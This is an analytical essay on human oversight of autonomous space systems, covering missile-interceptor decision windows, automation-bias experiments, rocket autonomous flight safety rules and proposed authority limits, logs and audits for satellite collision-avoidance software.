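Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, is to include interceptors based in orbit, with a demonstration by 2028. Such interceptors could hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Suppose that the engines burn for 180 seconds. Sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out where the missile is heading, and the nearest interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it:

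180 − 45 − 110 = 25 seconds

An officer would have 25 seconds to decide, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out whether the rocket is carrying a warhead or a satellite. The two kinds of launch can look much alike in the first minute. The officer would probably accept whatever result the software gave.

If the interceptor fired automatically and the officer could call it off in flight, the officer would also have most of the 110 seconds to decide. Changing from approval to veto would make the oversight more real in this case, although a veto sounds weaker. However, each false alarm would use up an interceptor, and another country might see it fire. The veto would also require a command link that works during an attack.

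The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical US early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has only seconds to evade an attacker. The article attributes the shortage of time largely to the distance to the ground, but a radio signal covers the 36,000 kilometers in about an eighth of a second. Most of the delay comes from people analyzing the threat and getting approval from their superiors, and a military can shorten that procedure. The article's argument about jamming is more convincing, because jamming could cut the link altogether.

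A 2003 accident shows how human oversight can fail when decisions must be made this quickly. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew, after the system classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to recognize general types of threat but had little practice at spotting false alarms, and much of their communications equipment had not arrived. The human in the loop had full power to hold fire but lacked the information and training to see that the system was wrong.

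### One controller and 400 satellites

Satellite controllers usually have hours to decide, so time is less of a problem. Suppose one controller watches 400 satellites that maneuver as often as the average Starlink satellite. The satellites would plan about 15 avoidance maneuvers in an eight-hour shift, or one every half hour. The controller could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the shift left.

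The hard part for the controller is staying attentive. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the controller will see a bad one about once in 650 shifts, or roughly every three years. All the other plans will be fine, and each one will make checking seem less necessary.

The controller will also reject some good plans. Suppose the controller catches a bad plan 60% of the time but wrongly rejects one good plan in 100. Over 10,000 plans, of which one is bad, the controller would have a 60% chance of stopping the bad one and would block about 100 good ones. Whether this makes the satellites safer depends on how dangerous the bad plan is compared with 100 missed or delayed avoidance maneuvers. Most of those maneuvers would have mattered little if the satellites use a collision-probability threshold as cautious as SpaceX's, but at a threshold of 1 in 100, at least one might well have prevented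 a collision.

### Experiments on attention and automation bias

Psychologists have studied these problems since the Second World War, mostly in aviation and radar work. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

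Automation adds a different problem, because people stop checking what a machine seems to be handling. In the main experiment in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 24 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engines for faults. They caught 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people only had to monitor the engines, and they caught the faults well in both conditions. The competing tasks seem to have caused much of the problem, which is a reason to be wary of giving satellite controllers other work on the assumption that monitoring takes no effort.

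In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half of the students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

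The work closest to satellite conjunctions comes from air traffic control. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with software that predicted when aircraft would come too close to each other. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the software worked. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at noticing it than they were without the software.

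More recent experiments concern AI advice in general. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This result casts doubt on Article 14, which relies on human overseers to catch such problems. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-rely on it, while those who knew the least tended to distrust it. A short training course might therefore make some controllers worse overseers.

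### When people make things worse

These studies measure how people perform when automation fails, which is only part of the comparison, because people also make mistakes when it hasn't failed. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, as an attacker might, while the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. In the Aeolus case of 2019, people made all the decisions and still lost contact with each other at the critical moment.

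A midair collision in 2002 is even closer to the problem of two satellites. A passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their automatic systems coordinated with each other, instructing the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. But a Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two screens with the main telephone system down, had told the passenger jet's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died. International aviation authorities later explicitly told pilots to follow the automatic system when its instructions conflict with a controller's.

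Aviation thus has a rule that puts a machine's instruction above a person's, for good reason. The machines had coordinated complementary maneuvers, and the controller did not know what those maneuvers were. If satellites coordinate through a shared board like the one in the Starling experiment, a controller who overrides one of them could cause the same kind of accident.

Even when there is time to think, adding a person does not reliably improve decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but made results worse when the AI was better. Controllers are therefore most useful in situations the software handles badly, such as a conjunction where the other operator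 has just phoned to report a failed thruster.

### From air traffic to orbit

The general tendencies probably apply to satellite controllers, because they come from how people divide their attention and not from anything special about aircraft. The experiments' percentages do not apply, because many participants were students working for a few hours, and the software failed far more often than an operator would accept in orbit. Failures are likely to be harder to notice when they are rarer.

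In other ways, spacecraft controllers are better off. They often have hours where air traffic controllers have minutes, so they can call a colleague or wait for new tracking data. They also don't have to watch a display continuously, because software can alert them to unusual plans, though it won't flag failures it can't recognize.

Satellite controllers also get very little feedback. Air traffic controllers see within minutes whether two aircraft stayed apart, but a satellite controller who approves a bad plan will probably see nothing go wrong, because even a conjunction with a 1 in 100 chance of collision usually ends safely. Years of experience may therefore make controllers more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

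Airport security has the same difficulty, since screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures and record whether the screeners notice. A satellite operator could do the same with faulty maneuver plans that the system would never carry out. One fake plan per shift would keep controllers in practice, and after 200 shifts the operator would know their detection rate to within about seven percentage points. A regulator could ask for that rate, which would be much better evidence of the quality of the oversight than a statement that a human is on the loop.

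## Authority granted in advance

Approval in real time works only if a controller has time, pays attention and can recognize a rare bad plan. People can instead do most of their work before and after the decision. Beforehand, they set authority limits, the bounds within which a system may act without approval, and test the system to show that it stays within them. Afterwards, they examine its records. American regulators already accept this arrangement for destroying rockets that stray off course.

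### From safety officer to onboard system

At every American launch range, a person used to decide whether to destroy a rocket in flight. Phipps describes how the Air Force's Mission Flight Control Officers did this in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*. The officer watched tracking data and compared the rocket's path with the planned trajectory and the zones that the range had to protect. If the rocket broke the safety rules, the officer sent a command to arm and fire the destruct system. This dispersed the propellants, so the rocket lost thrust and the debris fell within a controlled area.

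An autonomous flight safety system does the same job from the rocket itself. The self-contained unit finds its position with satellite navigation and with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Safety analysts still write the rules for the mission, but they finish before launch. During flight, redundant processors compare the results with those rules, and the unit destroys the rocket if the rocket breaks one. Herman adds in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that the system responds faster than the old one and works beyond the horizon, where ground equipment has no line of sight to the rocket.

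Many of these rules concern the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped now. Analysts draw limits on a map, allowing for delay, and the flight must end if the impact point crosses one. If a failing rocket's impact point is moving toward a town at 2 kilometers per second and the system takes one second to act, the limit must lie at least 2 kilometers short of the danger area. If a safety officer needs another four seconds to notice and respond, the limit must lie at least 10 kilometers short, which leaves less room for a healthy rocket to fly.

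### What the launch rules require

A single set of rules, Part 450, has governed all American launch and reentry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). If a foreseeable failure would cause, on average, more than one casualty per 1,000 occurrences in areas the operator cannot clear, the operator must usually be able to end the flight. If the figure exceeds one per 100, the system for ending the flight must meet a stricter reliability standard.

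The FAA's guidance document *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) allows either a person or a machine to end a flight. Either way, the operator must describe each rule in its licence application, including the measurements and numerical criteria that the system will use. The operator must also account for the time between a violation and the response. The FAA notes that when a person makes the decision, that person usually causes most of the delay. Operators should measure this delay by putting officers through simulated failures.

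The guidance recommends allowing a human officer to destroy a rocket that is behaving erratically in a way the written rules do not cover. But it warns that this takes considerable judgment and calls sufficient numerical rules "a far more reliable solution".

Operators must prove the system before relying on it. Under the FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), they must identify all computing that affects safety and set requirements for each item according to how critical it is. For the stricter class of flight safety system, analysts may assume a reliability of 99.9%. For the other class, the FAA's draft *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025) sets a proposed minimum of 90%, with 95% confidence. Reliability here includes not destroying a rocket that is flying normally.

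The change took about two decades. *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026) traces it from studies in the early 2000s to demonstrations in the mid-2010s. Early versions flew without control of the destruct system while engineers compared their decisions with the flight data. The first system with that control flew on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on February 19, 2017. According to the 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX’s CRS-10 launch*, the system removed ground-based flight control personnel and equipment from the control center.

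In 2019, military leaders directed launch companies at the two main American ranges to switch to autonomous flight safety systems by October 1, 2025. Launches from those ranges were rising from about ten a year to more than 100, and the old method needed staff and aging ground equipment for each launch. Autonomous systems are now standard there but not universal. United Launch Alliance got waivers for a few launches after the deadline, and the Space Force is keeping ground-based destruct equipment until October 2030 for military test vehicles that cannot switch.

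People also remain involved on launch day. SLD 30's *Flight Termination System*, a page from the unit that runs the Vandenberg range in California, lists requirements for a display that the range safety manager watches during the launch. It also lists test cases for validating each mission's rules beforehand.

### Starship's late destruction

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket veered off its expected trajectory after launching from Boca Chica, Texas. The autonomous system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after what the FAA (2023) called "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the delay lasted nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023).

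According to the FAA, the delay came after the command, so a safety officer who sent the same command by radio would probably have waited just as long. The failure raises more concern about how companies verify these systems than about delegating decisions to them, because hardware can fail to carry out decision rules that have been tested perfectly.

SpaceX investigated the accident itself, under FAA oversight, and listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. In its letter, the FAA did not ask SpaceX to put a human officer back in charge. The licence had covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a modification and show that it had carried out the actions that affected public safety. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX said its changes included a more reliable termination system.

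### Why orbit is harder

A flight safety system decides only whether to end the flight now. Avoidance software has to decide when to move, in which direction and how far, and whether to leave the maneuver to the other satellite. Rocket designers can also rely on destroying the rocket as a last resort, but satellites have no equivalent.

The launch system operates only until the rocket reaches orbit, usually within minutes, and analysts prepare new rules for the next mission. A satellite's limits may have to work for years while its software changes and other companies launch thousands of satellites around it. Launch operators can also keep people out of the most dangerous areas, but nobody clears other spacecraft out of a satellite's orbit, and those spacecraft may react to what the satellite does.

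The launch case therefore suggests only that regulators will let software take a drastic and irreversible step without human approval if people have defined the step narrowly and tested the system that takes it. For satellites, most of the difficulty is in defining the step.

### Evidence, decision and authority

Oktenli proposes dividing avoidance software into three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects are and how uncertain the estimates are. The decision layer compares the possible maneuvers, including their timing, cost and remaining risk. The authority layer determines which kinds of maneuver the software may start, under what conditions, and who can veto, widen or end that permission.

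In much simpler software, a single threshold for the collision probability (Pc) determines both when to maneuver and whether the software may do so without asking. An engineer who lowers the threshold to be more cautious therefore also gives the software permission to maneuver more often, perhaps without noticing. With a separate authority layer, the engineer could lower the threshold and the software would still have to ask before making any maneuver outside its permission.

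Oktenli would let software make small, reversible adjustments by itself. Large maneuvers, maneuvers near protected regions and cases where another spacecraft's intentions are unclear would need better evidence, coordination with the other operator or a person's approval.

The software should also have less authority as the data get worse, such as when the tracking is old or the models disagree, and when the operators cannot reach each other. It could still request new measurements, prepare options or carry out the safest response that people had approved for such conditions. Oktenli insists that the software should not gain more freedom merely because time is running out.

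Rockets appear to follow the opposite rule, with poor data leading to the most drastic action available. If an autonomous flight safety system loses all tracking data, it starts a countdown and destroys the rocket at zero, even though the rocket may be flying normally. The FAA advises delaying the destruction if the debris would threaten a populated area that the rocket would soon pass.

The two approaches are compatible because in both cases people decide in advance what the machine should do when it lacks good data. For a rocket that could turn toward a city, the safest action is usually to end the flight. For a satellite, it is often to keep to the published path, since other operators are planning around it. But doing less is not always safest for a satellite, and an operator has to work out the exceptions before they arise.

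### Limits for one satellite

Take an invented imaging satellite, flying alone at an altitude of 550 kilometers. Its operator might give the avoidance software these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The software may plan a maneuver if Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
| Maximum size | One maneuver may change the satellite's speed by no more than 5 centimeters per second |
| Protected neighbors | The new path must stay at least 50 kilometers from any crewed spacecraft. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator must have agreed to hold course |
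| Stale data | If the latest tracking of the other object is more than 12 hours old, the software must request new measurements and alert a controller, and may not maneuver without approval |

Cases above the threshold that break another limit go to a controller. If nobody answers, the satellite keeps to its published path.

Suppose that a dead rocket stage will cross the satellite's path in eight hours. Pc is 1 in 2,000 and the tracking is four hours old. Six hours before the crossing, the software plans to speed the satellite up by 3 centimeters per second. This puts it in a slightly higher and slower orbit, so it reaches the crossing point late. The shift along the orbit is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time:

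3 × 0.03 meters per second × 21,600 seconds ≈ 1,900 meters

The maneuver delays the satellite by about a quarter of a second, which is enough to avoid a collision. Because the maneuver is within every limit, the software carries it out and reports afterwards.

If the warning had come only one orbit (about 95 minutes) before the crossing, the same shift would have needed about 11 centimeters per second. That is more than twice the limit, so the software would have needed a controller's approval. Under the size limit, urgent cases therefore go to a controller who has little time to consider them. The operator could approve larger emergency maneuvers in advance, as long as the other object is debris and no crewed spacecraft is near. This would fit Oktenli's rule, because people would grant the extra authority beforehand, with time to test it.

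If the other object were a working satellite whose operator had not agreed to anything, the case would go to the controller whatever its size. The controller, unlike the software, could telephone the other operator and agree on which satellite should move.

The stale-data rule is the easiest to get wrong. In the earlier example, a rocket stage due to pass 150 meters away, with an uncertainty of 100 meters, gave a Pc of about 1 in 600. Suppose instead that the radars lose track of the stage and the uncertainty grows to 1,000 meters. By the same formula, Pc falls to about 1 in 20,000:

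(10² / (2 × 1,000²)) × exp(−150² / (2 × 1,000²)) ≈ 0.00005

The approach is no safer than before, but the figure is now below the threshold. Software that checked the threshold first would neither move the satellite nor alert anyone, so it has to check the age of the data first.

Limits like these would also change the controller's job. Starlink's fleet made 1,140 avoidance maneuvers a day in early 2026. If one in 100 fell outside the limits, controllers would see about 11 a day, which would take less than two hours at ten minutes each. Because each case would have been referred for a reason, controllers would be less likely to approve plans out of habit than if they saw all 1,140.

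### Public profiles and private records

Other operators could plan better if they knew a satellite's limits. In an interview with Constellations, a Kratos magazine, Jesus Bernal proposes a registry of authority profiles. Each profile would list a system's priorities, its degree of autonomy, the constraints on it and when people can override it. Another operator could look up the imaging satellite's profile and learn that it will not dodge a working satellite without an agreement.

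Under Bernal's scheme, a protective maneuver within the registered authority would be legally valid without human approval, and the operator could not later disown it. The operator would also be bound by any agreement its software made with another satellite within that authority. A maneuver outside that authority would create liability even if it did some good. Operators would have reason to describe their systems accurately, because registering too little authority would make a satellite less useful, while registering too much would expose its owner to legal claims.

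The penalty for helpful maneuvers seems too harsh, since an operator might let its satellite risk a collision rather than exceed its profile by a centimeter per second. Operators would also still have to share ephemerides, because a profile doesn't show which of its permitted maneuvers a satellite will make, or when. Military operators would probably reveal little. The idea is still one person's proposal, and the registry would share its name, IURUS, with the consulting firm that Bernal runs.

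Authority granted in advance also requires records of how the system used it. *Decisions without deciders*, an article in The Space Review, calls for systems to record their inputs, options and model version, and the authority under which they acted. It notes that ordinary logs seldom show which alternatives the software rejected. An explanation written afterwards by a second AI model is no substitute, because it may be plausible but false. The article recommends that buyers require these records in contracts and have suppliers demonstrate them before delivery.

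For the imaging satellite, a useful log entry would include the probability of collision (Pc), the age of the tracking data, each maneuver the software considered and its score, the software version, and the limit that allowed the choice. The software should log the same information when it decides not to move the satellite.

Bernal's standard for an auditor would be whether the decision was within the range that the design permitted, given the information available at the time, rather than whether a person would have made the same decision. A computer could check this for every entry by running the recorded inputs through the limits again. But a badly designed system would pass, because it would have done what its design allowed, so auditors also have to ask whether the limits themselves are sensible.

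### Audits by licensing agencies

Hejduk and colleagues built audits into their plan for the Starling experiment. The shared board on which operators claim or refuse a conjunction would keep a history, and each country's licensing agency could examine how the satellites it had licensed behaved. The agency would check that a satellite moved when necessary, that the operators involved were satisfied, and that its own licensees had kept to their licences. It would not need to decide which satellite should have moved. An operator that thought another was behaving badly could complain to the other operator's licensing agency.

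Audits of this kind can work even where countries apply different safety rules. But the board records only the conjunctions of operators who take part, and an operator with something to hide can choose not to.

An agency could review a random sample of the software's decisions instead of reading them all. If it found no violations in a sample of 300, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions broke the limits. For a large fleet, 1% could still be many decisions, so the agency would also want a computer to check the full record. The sample would be most useful for questions that need judgment, such as whether the software should have treated a case as unusual.

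### Objections

The people who write the limits cannot foresee every case. A satellite might lose half its thrust during a maneuver, or meet a spacecraft that is deliberately following it. Operators can reduce this problem by making software refer anything unfamiliar to a person, but the software may not recognize that a case is unfamiliar. The fallback of keeping to the published path can also be dangerous if another satellite is about to cross it. A controller who can intervene remains valuable for these cases, even if they approve none of the routine maneuvers.

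Software that learns from data is hard to certify. To be 95% confident that it breaks a limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, engineers need about 3,000 varied tests without a violation. For fewer than 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. Even at 1 error in a million, a fleet that makes 1.4 million checks a day could make more than one error daily. Simulators can run millions of tests, but the results hold only for situations like the simulated ones.

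Engineers can avoid certifying all of the learned software by putting a simpler program between it and the thrusters. The simple program rejects any proposed maneuver that is too large, passes too close to a protected neighbor or relies on old data. A rocket's flight safety system is similarly separate from the guidance system and can act without identifying why the guidance failed. The checking program only blocks forbidden maneuvers. It does not ensure that the learned software proposes a good maneuver, or any maneuver at all if the software fails to detect a danger. An operator would have to test for missed dangers separately, for example by comparing the software's risk estimates with a conventional calculation.

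Records can help prevent future collisions, even if they come too late for a satellite that has already collided, because most bad decisions in orbit don't cause one. If the imaging satellite's software had ignored ten close approaches because of stale data, all ten would probably have passed harmlessly, and an auditor could have found the fault before it destroyed anything. Someone has to read the records promptly, because if the agency waits a year, the fault could cause an accident in the meantime.

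States may also fail to enforce the limits. The FAA had strong leverage over Starship because SpaceX needed its permission for the next flight. A satellite operator with a 20-year licence needs no such permission to keep operating. An agency could create some leverage by making permission to launch replacement satellites depend on the audits. This would work well for large constellations, which need replacements constantly, but would do little about a company that never plans to launch again. It also would not reach operators licensed by a country that does not conduct audits.

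### Whether this is continuing supervision

Authority granted in advance could satisfy Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty if the article requires a state to supervise an activity as a whole rather than each maneuver. An agency would learn more from auditing decision records than it does from most current reports.

Approving the limits before launch, however, is only authorization. Continuing supervision requires the agency to keep examining the records and be able to order new limits, which the operator must be able to send to the satellites. A state that certified a fleet's software once and never read the reports would have a weak case that it was supervising the fleet.

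A regulator could guard against its own neglect by giving the authority an expiry date. The operator would submit its records each year, and the agency would renew or change the limits. If the authority lapsed, the satellites should keep avoiding collisions. They could use a narrower set of maneuvers that the agency had approved as a fallback, such as small, pre-tested ones to avoid debris. The same fallback would help if the operator went bankrupt, but only while someone kept sending the satellites fresh tracking data.
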